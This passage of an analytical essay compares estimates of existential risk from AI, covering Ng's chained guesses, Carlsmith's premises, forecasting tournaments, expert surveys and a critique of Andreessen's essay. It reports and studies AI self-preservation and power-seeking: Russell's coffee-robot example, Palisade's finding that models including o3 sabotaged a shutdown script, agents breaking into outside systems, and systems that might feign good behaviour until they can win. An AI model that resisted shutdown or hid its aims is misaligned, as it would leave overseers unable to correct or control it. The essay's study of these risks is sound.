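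Almost any correction to an estimate of one in ten million has to raise it, because there is hardly any room below it. A flaw in a middling estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. The same reasoning lowers estimates near 100 percent.

A better reply for Ng is that the combined risk now depends almost entirely on the alternative estimate. If the remaining 10 percent goes to an estimate of 0.01 percent, the combined risk is about one in 100,000. The average can also mislead. In the first example, the risk is either practically zero or 5 percent, and nobody believes it is 0.5 percent. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, makes a related point about steps whose probabilities are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was 1.6 percent, but he preferred to stress that we more likely than not live in a world where the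 risk is below 3 percent. That is useful to know, but someone who can't tell which world they live in still has to plan for both.

The difference matters for what people should do. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths over the century, fewer than many ordinary hazards cause in a year. A 0.5 percent chance amounts to 40 million. Sceptics sometimes object that if tiny probabilities of enormous harm count, anyone can demand anything by describing a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". The objection would be good if Ng's figure were right, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

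### A billion years

Ng also told the senators that if AI has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing extinction in any 100-year period, we should expect it to happen in about one billion years. This is correct if the risk never changes. One in ten million per century is one in a billion per year, and the average wait for an event with a constant yearly risk *h* is 1/*h* years.

A constant risk makes sense for asteroids, because the number that cross the Earth's orbit doesn't depend on progress in computing. Ord and colleagues cite the same figure, about one in a billion a year, for a large impact. RAND researchers who compared six threats to civilisation also expected the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay constant, but they thought global catastrophic risk as a whole was likely to rise over the coming decade.

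The risk from AI depends on what people build, so it could change over time. If it doubled every ten years but still added up to one in ten million over the first century, extinction would become more likely than not within about 330 years. Or nearly all the danger might come in the two decades when AI first overtakes people, after which engineers will have either solved the problem or failed. Humanity would then probably be safe for good if it got through those decades, so an average wait would be meaningless. Nobody knows how the risk will change, and Ng's estimate for the first century is compatible with either pattern, as well as with a constant risk, so restating it as a billion-year wait adds no information.

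### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith had published an estimate two and a half years before Ng called for estimates of this kind. It gives a percentage for each of six premises about the period up to 2070, and each percentage assumes that the earlier premises are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would do for them (65 percent).
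2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 percent).
5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
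6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, and wrote that the technology had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Part of such a rise could come from thinking that recent progress has made the first two premises nearly certain, without any change of mind about how dangerous AI is. The other four premises multiply to about 10 percent.

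Carlsmith's premises do not match Ng's steps exactly, but they can be grouped to show where the two men part.

| | Carlsmith | Ng |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system goes badly wrong | 13.5% (premises 1 to 4) | 0.1% |
| Nobody stops it | 40% (premise 5) | 0.01% (1% × 1%) |
| The outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% (premise 6) | Already included, since he counts only extinction |
| Total | About 5% by 2070 | 0.00001% over 100 years |

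Ng and Carlsmith differ by a factor of about 135 on the first row and by a factor of 3,800 on the other two combined, so they disagree more about what happens after an AI system has gone wrong. Someone who accepted Ng's 0.1 percent for a rogue system and Carlsmith's figures for the rest would get about one in 2,600, compared with Ng's one in ten million.

Part of the gap arises because Carlsmith counts humanity's permanent loss of power even if everyone survives, while Ng counts only extinction. But that can't explain all of it. If one in a hundred of Carlsmith's catastrophes killed everybody, the risk of extinction would still be 0.05 percent, or about 5,000 times Ng's figure.

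On the first row, Ng and Carlsmith disagree mainly about what counts as a dangerous goal. Ng's rogue AI has to choose a goal that involves wiping out humanity, which sounds bizarre, whereas Carlsmith's systems need only have some unintended goal that more power would help them reach, with people in the way. Ng is reassured that AI systems know what people want. Carlsmith replies that a system can know this without caring about it, just as a program built to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent, even if it learns what people mean by "good". But he also thinks that training systems hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, which is partly why he gave his third premise a probability of only 40 percent.

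Carlsmith agrees with Ng that people would fight back. He expects smaller failures to come first, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and thinks these could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. He therefore gives humanity a 60 percent chance of keeping control even after power-seeking AI has done a trillion dollars of damage. Ng's figures imply a 99.99 percent chance of stopping a rogue AI. Carlsmith is less confident because he thinks a misaligned system may behave well until it has a good chance of winning, competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage, and AI may improve too quickly for people to learn from each failure. Ng did not address these points in his statement, except to say that people are getting better at identifying AI risks.

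### How far to trust a chain of guesses

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put Carlsmith's premises to superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than he had to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three, including 5 percent instead of 40 for humanity permanently losing power. They too disagreed with him mostly about the later stages. Their median answers to the six premises multiply to about 0.2 percent, but when asked directly about the whole argument they said 1 percent. The product of the medians need not match the direct estimate, but a fivefold gap suggests that splitting the argument into premises affects the answer.

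Yudkowsky thinks multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps usually pushes the answer down. People dislike giving probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent, so every extra step makes the product smaller. Six steps at 50 percent each give 1.6 percent, and 23 steps give about one in eight million, which is close to Ng's result without any extreme guesses. A sceptic can always find another step, and people also forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome. Ng used only three steps and got a tiny answer because each of his guesses was tiny, so he can't fairly be accused of padding the list.

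A pessimist can do the same thing in reverse by listing everything that has to go right. If humanity's survival requires ten safeguards to hold, and each has a 90 percent chance, the chance of catastrophe is about 65 percent. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by reworking his argument with three premises instead of six, and again with premises about things going well. He kept the answer near 5 percent each time, but admitted that this was a weak check because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. His results ranged from about 1 percent with low guesses throughout to about 40 percent with high ones, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood.

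Yudkowsky advises against ever reasoning this way, which seems too strong. In a related discussion on Facebook, someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Carlsmith adds that forecasting the conclusion directly can hide how many things have to happen first. Writing down the steps also lets a reader see which guess to dispute. The weakness of Ng's second guess would be much harder to spot if he had given only the final figure of one in ten million.

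The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to all such figures. Ng had supported his first guess by citing their view that current AI is already good at avoiding accidental harm. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that there are no similar past events from which to calculate the risk of extinction from AI and no reliable theory from which to derive it, so the estimates are "feelings dressed up as numbers".

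A good forecasting record doesn't do much to justify an estimate either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure which was better. They use this argument against high estimates, because they think people who want to restrict AI have to justify their numbers first. But it also applies to Ng's estimate, since no track record could show that one in ten million is closer to the truth than 1 percent.

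Individual steps are easier to check. For example, researchers can measure how often one AI system reports another's misconduct, and whether systems from different companies miss the same things. These results could not settle what will happen over a century, but they would let the agencies that Ng wanted to fund estimate his second step from evidence instead of guessing.

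## Forecasters and researchers who disagree about the odds

Like Ng, Andreessen and Marcus, Yann LeCun thinks AI risk is overhyped. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, but *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists his p(doom) as 0 percent, Hinton's as about 50 percent and Yudkowsky's as almost 100. LeCun and Hinton both spent decades developing the technology behind today's AI, so ignorance of how it works can't explain their disagreement.

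The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people make predictions, has tried to find out why estimates of AI risk differ so much. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments about threats to humanity, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

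Perhaps the two sides had not spent long enough on each other's arguments, so in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction below 1 percent in the tournament. Nine of these were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the institute expected each of them to give more than 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested the first candidates for this "concerned" group.

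The participants argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls every two weeks, usually with a moderator. On the calls, each person had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read introductory material on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

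They had to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrower than usual and covered only human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous would not count.

| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
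|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.1% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate accounted for little of even this small change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

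The sceptics put the risk much higher than Ng did. His one in ten million is 0.00001 percent. By the end, even the lowest estimate in the group was ten times that, and the median was 12,000 times that. The group's estimates included the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, but this can hardly account for the whole difference. Several sceptics also objected to the idea that they were unconcerned, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

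### What would change their minds

Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would shift people's estimates and would usually be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR (the organisation that later examined Anthropic's data) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild".

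The median sceptic thought this had a 1 percent chance of happening, but would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 percent to 1 percent if it did. The median concerned participant gave it a 25 percent chance, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent if it happened and about 23 percent if it did not. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether it happened would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

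If very sceptical forecasters don't expect evidence to change their minds soon, that is partly a matter of arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone now at 0.1 percent can therefore give at most a 10 percent chance to reaching 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent.

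Unlikely events could still change estimates of the risk a lot. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents, the median sceptic would raise their estimate to 1.3 percent. The median concerned participant would lower theirs to 2 percent if experts their group had chosen agreed on a theoretical solution to how to give AI the right goals. The same news would not change the median sceptic's estimate.

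Neither group expected progress in mathematics to change its estimate of the risk much. If AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12 percent instead of 0.10, and the median concerned participant would put it at 20 percent instead of about 24. Judging by those answers, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 should hardly change either group's view of the danger, though it may change their forecasts of AGI.

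For each group, the most informative question to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster's estimate would rise to 5 percent, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would treat a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable for one person, but if everyone waits for everyone else, a group could hold on to a mistake for a long time.

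### Why so little converged

Misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for the disagreement. After the project, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The groups also agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields.

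The two groups disagreed about what would happen next and how quickly. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. When the institute extended the period to a thousand years and included outcomes such as the loss of half the population or very low human well-being, the groups gave similar odds, 40 percent for the concerned and 30 percent for the sceptics. Many of the sceptics therefore thought the danger was real but centuries away, a more careful version of Ng's view from 2015.

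The difficulty of killing everyone, which Ng relies on, explains less of the gap. The institute also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. That would leave up to three billion survivors, and the medians were still 1 percent and 32 percent.

The two groups' answers rested on different ideas about what is normal. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out this century. The concerned group pointed to the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents, and thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

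Readers disputed what this meant in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. One suggested that the concerned group relied on theory because anyone who predicts a break with history has no precedent to cite. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that if an argument doesn't persuade intelligent people with a good record of prediction, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. This reader added that superforecasters lose little by admitting a mistake, while safety researchers may enjoy believing that their work could save the world.

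That reply is weaker because superforecasters earned their reputation on shorter-range questions than this one. In one comparison that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Superforecasters have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the 2022 tournament, they expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. That error is a reason to distrust the sceptics' date of 2450, but it is little evidence about whether a very capable system would try to kill anyone.

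### What researchers say when asked for a number

The institute chose its 22 participants because they disagreed, so their answers can't show how common either view is. The largest published survey that can show this is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people replied. Random subsets of the respondents each gave a probability for one of three versions of the catastrophe.

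| What the researchers gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome as in the first row, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The 5 percent includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered, though it is often quoted as the chance of extinction alone. It is also the median of widely varying answers. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. Yet 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, so many respondents were optimistic overall but still saw a real chance of disaster.

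The respondents also shared many of Marcus's worries. When Grace and colleagues asked which dangers deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, 86 percent chose the spread of false information and 73 percent chose dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses.

Only 15 percent of the people who received the invitation took part, and those who find the subject silly may have been less likely to reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them were written from the perspective of "AI-doomers", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague, paid people to take part, and looked for signs of bias but found none large enough to matter much. Even if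 everyone who didn't take part thought the risk was zero, the respondents who put it at 10 percent or more would make up about 6 percent of the researchers invited, or around a thousand people with recent publications in the field.

The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. The outcome in the table's second row is one way the outcome in the first row could happen, so it can't be more likely, but its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so each group may have been consistent, but the median of a large random sample should not double when the question becomes narrower. The forecasts of when AI will overtake people are even more sensitive to wording. The respondents' combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116.

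Giving people examples can shift their answers even more. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other rare events. The way a question is asked can therefore change untrained people's estimates by more than the 500,000-fold difference between Ng's estimate and the median researcher's. AI researchers are used to numbers, so their estimates may vary less.

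People also answer differently when the question doesn't mention extinction. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey that used open questions, and argues that researchers asked what worries them will name misinformation, job loss and surveillance. This is compatible with the 5 percent figure, because someone can think a disaster has a one in twenty chance of happening and still mention other worries first.

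### Two pictures of AI

In a smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) questioned 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academics. Some of the statements he put to them closely match the positions of Ng, Andreessen and Marcus.

| Statement | Whose view it tests | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | Ng's | 42% |
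| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | Andreessen's | 37% |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | Marcus denies it | 27% |

Each of the three men therefore had substantial support, and Marcus perhaps the most. But 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent thought such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so they thought the risks were overstated but not negligible.

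Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that its makers could always turn it off and that the risks were exaggerated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The first group was less familiar with AI safety ideas. Instrumental convergence is one of the main steps in the argument for existential risk, but only 21 percent of all respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it.

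Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the arguments, but his data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers in the sample, most of whom came through the fellowship programme that funded the survey, know these terms because of their jobs. When Field gave respondents short texts about AI risk, their opinions barely changed.

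The adversarial collaboration is stronger evidence against his suggestion. Its sceptics studied the arguments for a median of 80 hours and could explain them well, but their median estimate of the risk rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Ignorance may explain why some engineers have never thought about the risk, but it does not explain sceptics like Ng, who sought out people who were worried about it.

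### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel roughly once a month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' claims that superintelligence was imminent. The typical expert was therefore closer to the sceptics on timing.

Experts may have been too cautious about AI's progress in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts about science in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. The proof came fourteen months later. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 had expected AI to take 27 years to solve such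 a problem.

In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period, and it published the answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 percent if AI remained merely a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if by then it could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. Such a catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people but could fall far short of extinction, so Ng could accept either estimate without changing his own. The fivefold difference shows how much the experts' estimates depend on the speed of progress, which they have tended to underestimate.

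Superforecasters think smaller AI disasters are likely. They gave a median 70 percent chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62 percent for the experts and 35 percent for the general public.

### Ng's objection to averages

The adversarial collaboration shows why Ng had reason to distrust averaged opinions. The final medians were 0.12 percent and 20 percent. Their ordinary average is about 10 percent, but their geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is about 1.5 percent. The choice of formula changes the answer more than sixfold, and nothing about AI determines which one is right.

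The choice of people matters at least as much. When researchers asked the audience of a public event at Harvard a version of Grace and colleagues' question, the average answer was 50.5 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Averaging works well when people make independent errors, because guesses that are too high cancel out guesses that are too low. It can't remove errors that most people in the group share, and people who read the same books and work for the same few companies probably share some.

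Ng's method has the same problem, because it multiplies three of his own opinions. Surveys can test claims about what experts believe. Half of the published researchers who answered gave the danger a probability of 5 percent or more, so it is not obviously absurd to everyone who understands the technology. There is no consensus that the risk is negligible or that disaster is likely.

A single probability also doesn't show how much its author knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes splitting each expert's confidence into three parts: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who says 25 percent might mean 25 percent certainty that it will happen, 75 percent certainty that it won't, and no ignorance. Or the expert might mean 0.1 percent, 0.3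 percent and 99.6 percent, because 0.1 is also a quarter of the 0.4 percent that isn't ignorance. In the first case the expert has strong reasons to think that humanity will probably be fine, and in the second the expert has almost no evidence either way. Whenever someone gives policymakers a probability, Lohn wants them to also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

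## Andreessen's essay "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen rejects probability estimates like these because he thinks people who fear extinction misunderstand what a computer program is. Shin (2023) reports that Andreessen wrote his 7,000-word essay in June 2023 because a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) describes AI as a program like any other, which people own and control. He expects it to give every child an infinitely patient tutor, speed up science and reduce deaths in war by helping commanders make better decisions. He then discusses five fears about AI and accepts only the fifth, that it will make it easier for bad people to do bad things.

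| The fear | Andreessen's answer |
|---|---|
| AI will kill everyone | A machine is not alive, so it has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone |
| AI will ruin society with hate speech and misinformation | A few limits on content are reasonable, but any system of limits grows into censorship by a small elite |
| AI will take all the jobs | Higher productivity lowers prices, and people spend the savings on new things, which creates new jobs |
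| AI will cause crippling inequality | Owners of a technology earn most by selling it to everyone, so the benefits spread |
| AI will help bad people do bad things | It will, but nearly all those things are already crimes, and defenders can use AI too |

In Andreessen's own view, the greatest danger is that China, rather than the United States and its allies, will dominate AI.

### Goals without life

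Andreessen argues against the risk of extinction in only a few sentences. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", the mistake of giving a thing a property that its kind can't have, such as giving a number a weight. Evolution prepared animals over billions of years to fight for survival, but AI is mathematics and code running on computers, so in his view it has no wants or goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

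The argument depends on the premise that only living things have goals. A writer for Point Nine, another venture capital firm, joked in *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* that Andreessen's sentence would do well in a contest for packing in questionable assumptions.

A chess program isn't alive either. A traditional one looks many moves ahead by listing its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. It scores the positions it reaches and plays the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for the program. If the opponent blocks an attack on one side of the board, the program may attack on the other. That change of plan results from the search, without anyone having written an instruction for it. A toaster can't change its plan in this way because it doesn't search for alternatives when something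 goes wrong.

Andreessen is surely right that the chess program has no goals if a goal is a felt desire. But the argument for existential risk depends only on the plain sense that Yudkowsky and Soares use, in which a system has a goal if it keeps choosing whatever leads to a certain result and changes its methods when something gets in the way. The chess program can beat a person this way whether or not it enjoys winning.

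Programs can also have aims that nobody explicitly gave them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recalled a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This usefully described how the program played, although no line of its code contained such a rule. Language models are even harder to interpret than chess programs.

Andreessen's argument about evolution is stronger than his argument about life. In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador developed the same idea about evolution, writing that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". People may fear clever machines because the clever animals they know best are competitive primates.

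Russell answered LeCun and Zador with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a person nearby will switch the robot off on the way, and that the robot can prevent this by disabling the person. It delivers the coffee 90 percent of the time if it leaves the person alone and 100 percent of the time if it disables them. A program that always picks the action with the highest expected reward will disable the person, even if it has no hatred or survival instinct.

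LeCun replied that no competent engineer would build a machine with such an objective and no safeguards. In this example, any penalty worth more than a tenth of a coffee would stop the robot. But its designers have to foresee the behaviour, or describe harm well enough to cover cases they did not foresee, and then get the machine to follow the description. This is the problem in step 2 of the argument for existential risk, and it arises whether or not the machine is alive.

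So Andreessen is partly right. A machine has no inborn hostility or wish to live, and what it pursues depends on how people train it and what they ask it to do. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a computer to wake up and resent its makers, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect that.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel replied to the essay a week after it appeared, in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. He mainly disputed Andreessen's claim that people control AI. He wrote that it is "obviously false" that builders completely control whatever they build, and that a hacker like Andreessen should know this. One of his examples was the Chernobyl nuclear power station, whose builders did not want a meltdown. The reactor got out of control even though it had no goals. The example shows that proving AI has no goals would not prove that people control it, though it can't show that a machine would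 seek power.

The literary scholar Alan Jacobs observes in his notes on the essay that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" when describing its benefits but treats it as mere code when discussing its dangers. Andreessen could reply that an AI tutor's compassion is also just a way of behaving. That would make his position consistent, but it would also mean that AI could behave dangerously without having an inner life.

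A more serious tension in the essay comes from its passage on censorship, where Andreessen predicts that AI will probably be the "control layer for everything in the world". If he is right, a misaligned system would not have to seize power by force, because people would already have given it much of that power.

### Whether the danger can be tested

Andreessen also calls the fear of extinction unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He says the only reply he hears is that he can't prove extinction won't happen, and Ng makes the same complaint.

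Nobody can test the final step, since no one would be left to record the result. Scientists study other disasters they can't test in full. To judge whether smoke from hundreds of burning cities would cause a nuclear winter, for example, they measure how smoke behaves after large fires and how volcanic eruptions cool the climate, and then debate how these parts of the theory combine.

The argument about AI also has parts of this kind. Instrumental convergence implies that some systems will resist being switched off even if nobody has trained them to protect themselves, and Bostrom wrote about it before any language model could resist. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some of the models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script and kept working. In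 2026 AI agents went further and broke into outside computer systems, though sceptics dispute how much those incidents show, including Jerry Kaplan in an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*.

The Palisade result falls far short of a takeover. The models may have learned in training that finishing the problems earns a reward, and they could do nothing to stop a person from cutting their power. But Andreessen's theory can also be tested, because a program with no goals should have no reason to prefer finishing its task to being shut down. The result fits his theory less well than it fits the one he calls unscientific.

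Some people who expect superintelligence have also made predictions with dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gives a better than even chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20 percent. They also made predictions for 2027, which anyone will be able to check by the end of that year. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online shop Steam and control a robot folding laundry at roughly human speed.

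Probabilistic predictions are harder to refute. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Suppose someone trusts Christiano as much as a sceptic who puts the chance at 1 percent. If the year passes without such a system, trust in Christiano should fall from 50 percent to about 40, because he gave that outcome a 67 percent chance and the sceptic gave it 99. If the system does appear, trust in him should rise to about 97 percent. A year without such a system would therefore be weak evidence against Christiano, and only against his timing, because a system that arrives in 2035 could be just as dangerous.

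Andreessen's objection has more force against Carlsmith's suggestion that a misaligned system might behave well while it waits for a chance to act. Even good behaviour is then consistent with danger, and Andreessen is right to distrust reasoning that can explain any observation. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how much it matters that present systems generally seem "pretty nice".

Researchers can avoid this problem by looking for evidence that would distinguish a well-meaning system from one that is pretending. They can test whether a model behaves worse when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching, or study its internal workings for signs of deception. If repeated searches find nothing, using methods known to catch deception planted on purpose, estimates of the danger should fall, and Andreessen's criticism is fair to any believer who would not lower theirs.

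Andreessen also had good reason to ask how we would know we were entering a danger zone. The pause letter of March 2023 asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and companies have since built many of those without a catastrophe. The letter did not predict that the next model would kill anyone, but it also did not explain why it chose GPT-4 as the threshold.

### The comparison with a cult

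After calling the thesis unscientific, Andreessen turns to the motives of the people who hold it. He divides them into "Baptists", who sincerely want restrictions, and "bootleggers", who would profit from them. He suspects that some builders of AI confess guilt to claim importance, and he says that professional safety researchers are paid to be afraid.

Andreessen claims that AI risk has become a cult. He takes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation after which everything will be different, and inserts AI into it in brackets. In his version, the transformation is the arrival of AI, the dramatic events that might avert it are bans and airstrikes on data centres, and believers are rewarded by being proved right.

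The definition fits Andreessen's own essay nearly as well. He too expects a transformation, including curing all diseases and reaching the stars, and he ends by calling the engineers building it heroes. Neither comparison is evidence about what AI will do.

The call for airstrikes comes from Yudkowsky, who wrote in Time in March 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a data centre that broke an international ban. Andreessen presents this as the position of the whole movement, though the one-sentence statement on extinction contained no such proposal. Jacobs calls Yudkowsky "scarcely a typical critic". Jacobs agrees with Andreessen's conclusion, since he sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, but he complains that Andreessen promised to consider the arguments on their merits and called people names instead.

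The survey by Grace and colleagues found the fear widespread among published AI researchers, most of whom have no connection with the Californian subculture. This counts against the view that the subculture produced the fear. Hinton's behavior is also hard to reconcile with Andreessen's account. Andreessen tells readers to watch what worried AI builders do and ignore what they say, but Hinton had left Google a month before the essay appeared so that he could speak freely about the danger.

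A milder version of the charge is fair. Many of the most worried people live near one another, read the same writers and depend on the same few donors. A group like that can become overconfident, though the same could be said of venture capitalists.

### The record of false alarms

Andreessen's other general argument is historical. He writes that every technology that matters, from electric lighting to cars, radio and the internet, has set off a moral panic, spreading fear that it would destroy society or the world. His evidence is the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old warnings about new technology, many of which now look ridiculous. Ng has appealed to the same list.

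Andreessen admits that many new technologies have done harm and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to fear. This admission weakens his argument more than he seems to notice. If every important technology causes a panic, whether it is harmless or dangerous, then the panic about AI is not evidence of either danger or safety.

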